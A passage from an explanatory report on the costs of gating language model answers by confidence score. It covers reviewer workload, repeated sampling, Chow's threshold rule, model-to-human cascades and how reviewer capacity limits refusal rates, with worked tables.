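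This argument is theoretical, and there is little direct evidence on how workload affects the performance of people who review language model output. Recent frameworks recommend that organisations measure the effect themselves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) suggests plotting reviewers' error rates against their daily workload and capping review time below the point where errors begin to rise. The cap protects review quality, but any work above it still goes into the backlog. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the cases to see how many of the errors reviewers catch at their normal workload.

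People can also respond to too many refusals by switching off the gate. The tests by Alves and Vermeersch and Younesi don't measure this effect because they used fixed sets of questions and tasks, with no users. It could easily outweigh a difference in accuracy. In the SQuAD test, the text-only predictor's strict gate caught 94% of errors, and the probe's gate caught 84%. If staff bypassed the strict gate for half of their work, it would catch only 47%, so the probe's gate would prevent more silent failures if they left it on.

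### Paying for a better score

A more accurate confidence score reduces both errors and unnecessary refusals, but some of the best scores require sampling the model repeatedly. Whether the extra sampling is worth the money depends on what the fallback costs.

In the marking test, 1,000 decisions cost $1.64 with Haiku and $9.49 with Opus. Taking five Haiku samples per decision would cost $8.20, almost as much as sending every case to Opus. The cascade based on stated confidence cost about $2.30. Repeated sampling therefore makes little sense when the fallback is a stronger model that costs about six times as much.

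The four extra samples look much cheaper when the fallback is a person. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and needs 2 minutes per case, each review costs $1. The samples add $6.56 per 1,000 decisions, so they save money if they prevent at least seven unnecessary reviews per 1,000.

A system can also draw extra samples only when a first check is inconclusive. Younesi's gate first checks signals that need no extra generations and lets the agent act if they are clearly good. If 30% of cases then need four more samples, the average is 2.2 generations per case, compared with 5 if every case got the extra samples.

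### Choosing the threshold

Chow's rule compares the cost of a wrong answer, *w*, with the cost of a refusal. A realistic refusal cost has two parts. One is what the fallback takes in time, money and delay, which we can call *c*. The other is the harm if the fallback is also wrong, which happens with some probability *q*. The gate should accept an answer with a probability *p* of being right when (1 − *p*)*w* < *c* + *qw*, which gives

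*p* > 1 − *q* − *c*/*w*

If a review takes 2 minutes and a correction takes 40, a perfect reviewer gives the earlier threshold of 0.95. If the reviewer gets 5% of such cases wrong, the threshold falls to 0.90. If the fallback is just as likely to be wrong as the model, there is no reason to refuse, however low the confidence is.

The best threshold therefore depends on the whole system. This table uses the probe's results on familiar questions for 10,000 answers a day, assuming that the accepted answers only just meet each accuracy target. The last three columns add up the hours spent on reviews and on correcting errors:

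| Accuracy target | Refusals | Errors accepted | 10 minutes per error | 40 minutes per error | 40 minutes per error, reviewers miss 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 1,900 | 317 | 1,267 | 1,267 |
| 90% | 1,450 | 855 | 191 | 618 | 688 |
| 95% | 3,790 | 310 | 178 | 333 | 439 |
| 97% | 6,180 | 115 | 225 | 282 | 401 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | 333 | 333 | 460 |

If an error takes 10 minutes to correct, the 95% target takes the fewest total hours of these options. If an error takes 40 minutes, the 97% target takes fewer total hours than the 95% target, although it requires 26 reviewers instead of 16. In that case, the gate with a 95% target takes as many total hours as reviewing every answer.

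The table leaves out the delay from waiting. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assigns a fixed cost to each case sent to a person, plus a congestion cost that grows faster as the queue gets longer. With one reviewer, each extra 2-minute case adds about 50 minutes of combined delay across all cases at a load of 80%, and about 800 minutes at 95%. This added delay is a reason to accept more low-value, reversible cases when the queue is long, but not to relax the gate for payments that nobody can recover.

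A system with several fallbacks needs several thresholds. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that passes cases from a small model to a large one and then to a person. It adds up the system's error rate, compute cost and refusal rate, with a weight for each of the last two. Bouchard shows that the thresholds in a cascade of models are best set when the last dollar spent at each one buys the same gain in accuracy. The same reasoning applies to human reviewers. If escalating more cases to a larger model prevents one error for every extra $2, and escalating more to reviewers prevents one for every extra $10, the company should send more cases to the larger model and fewer to the reviewers.

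Sometimes the number of reviewers limits how many answers the gate can refuse. A company that keeps its 17 reviewers at a 90% load can send them about 3,670 cases a day, so the gate has to accept at least 63% of the answers. The probe reaches almost exactly that coverage at 95% accuracy on familiar questions, but on the unfamiliar datasets it could accept only 39% of the answers even at 90% accuracy. The company would then have to tolerate an error rate above 10%, hire more reviewers or let the invoices wait.
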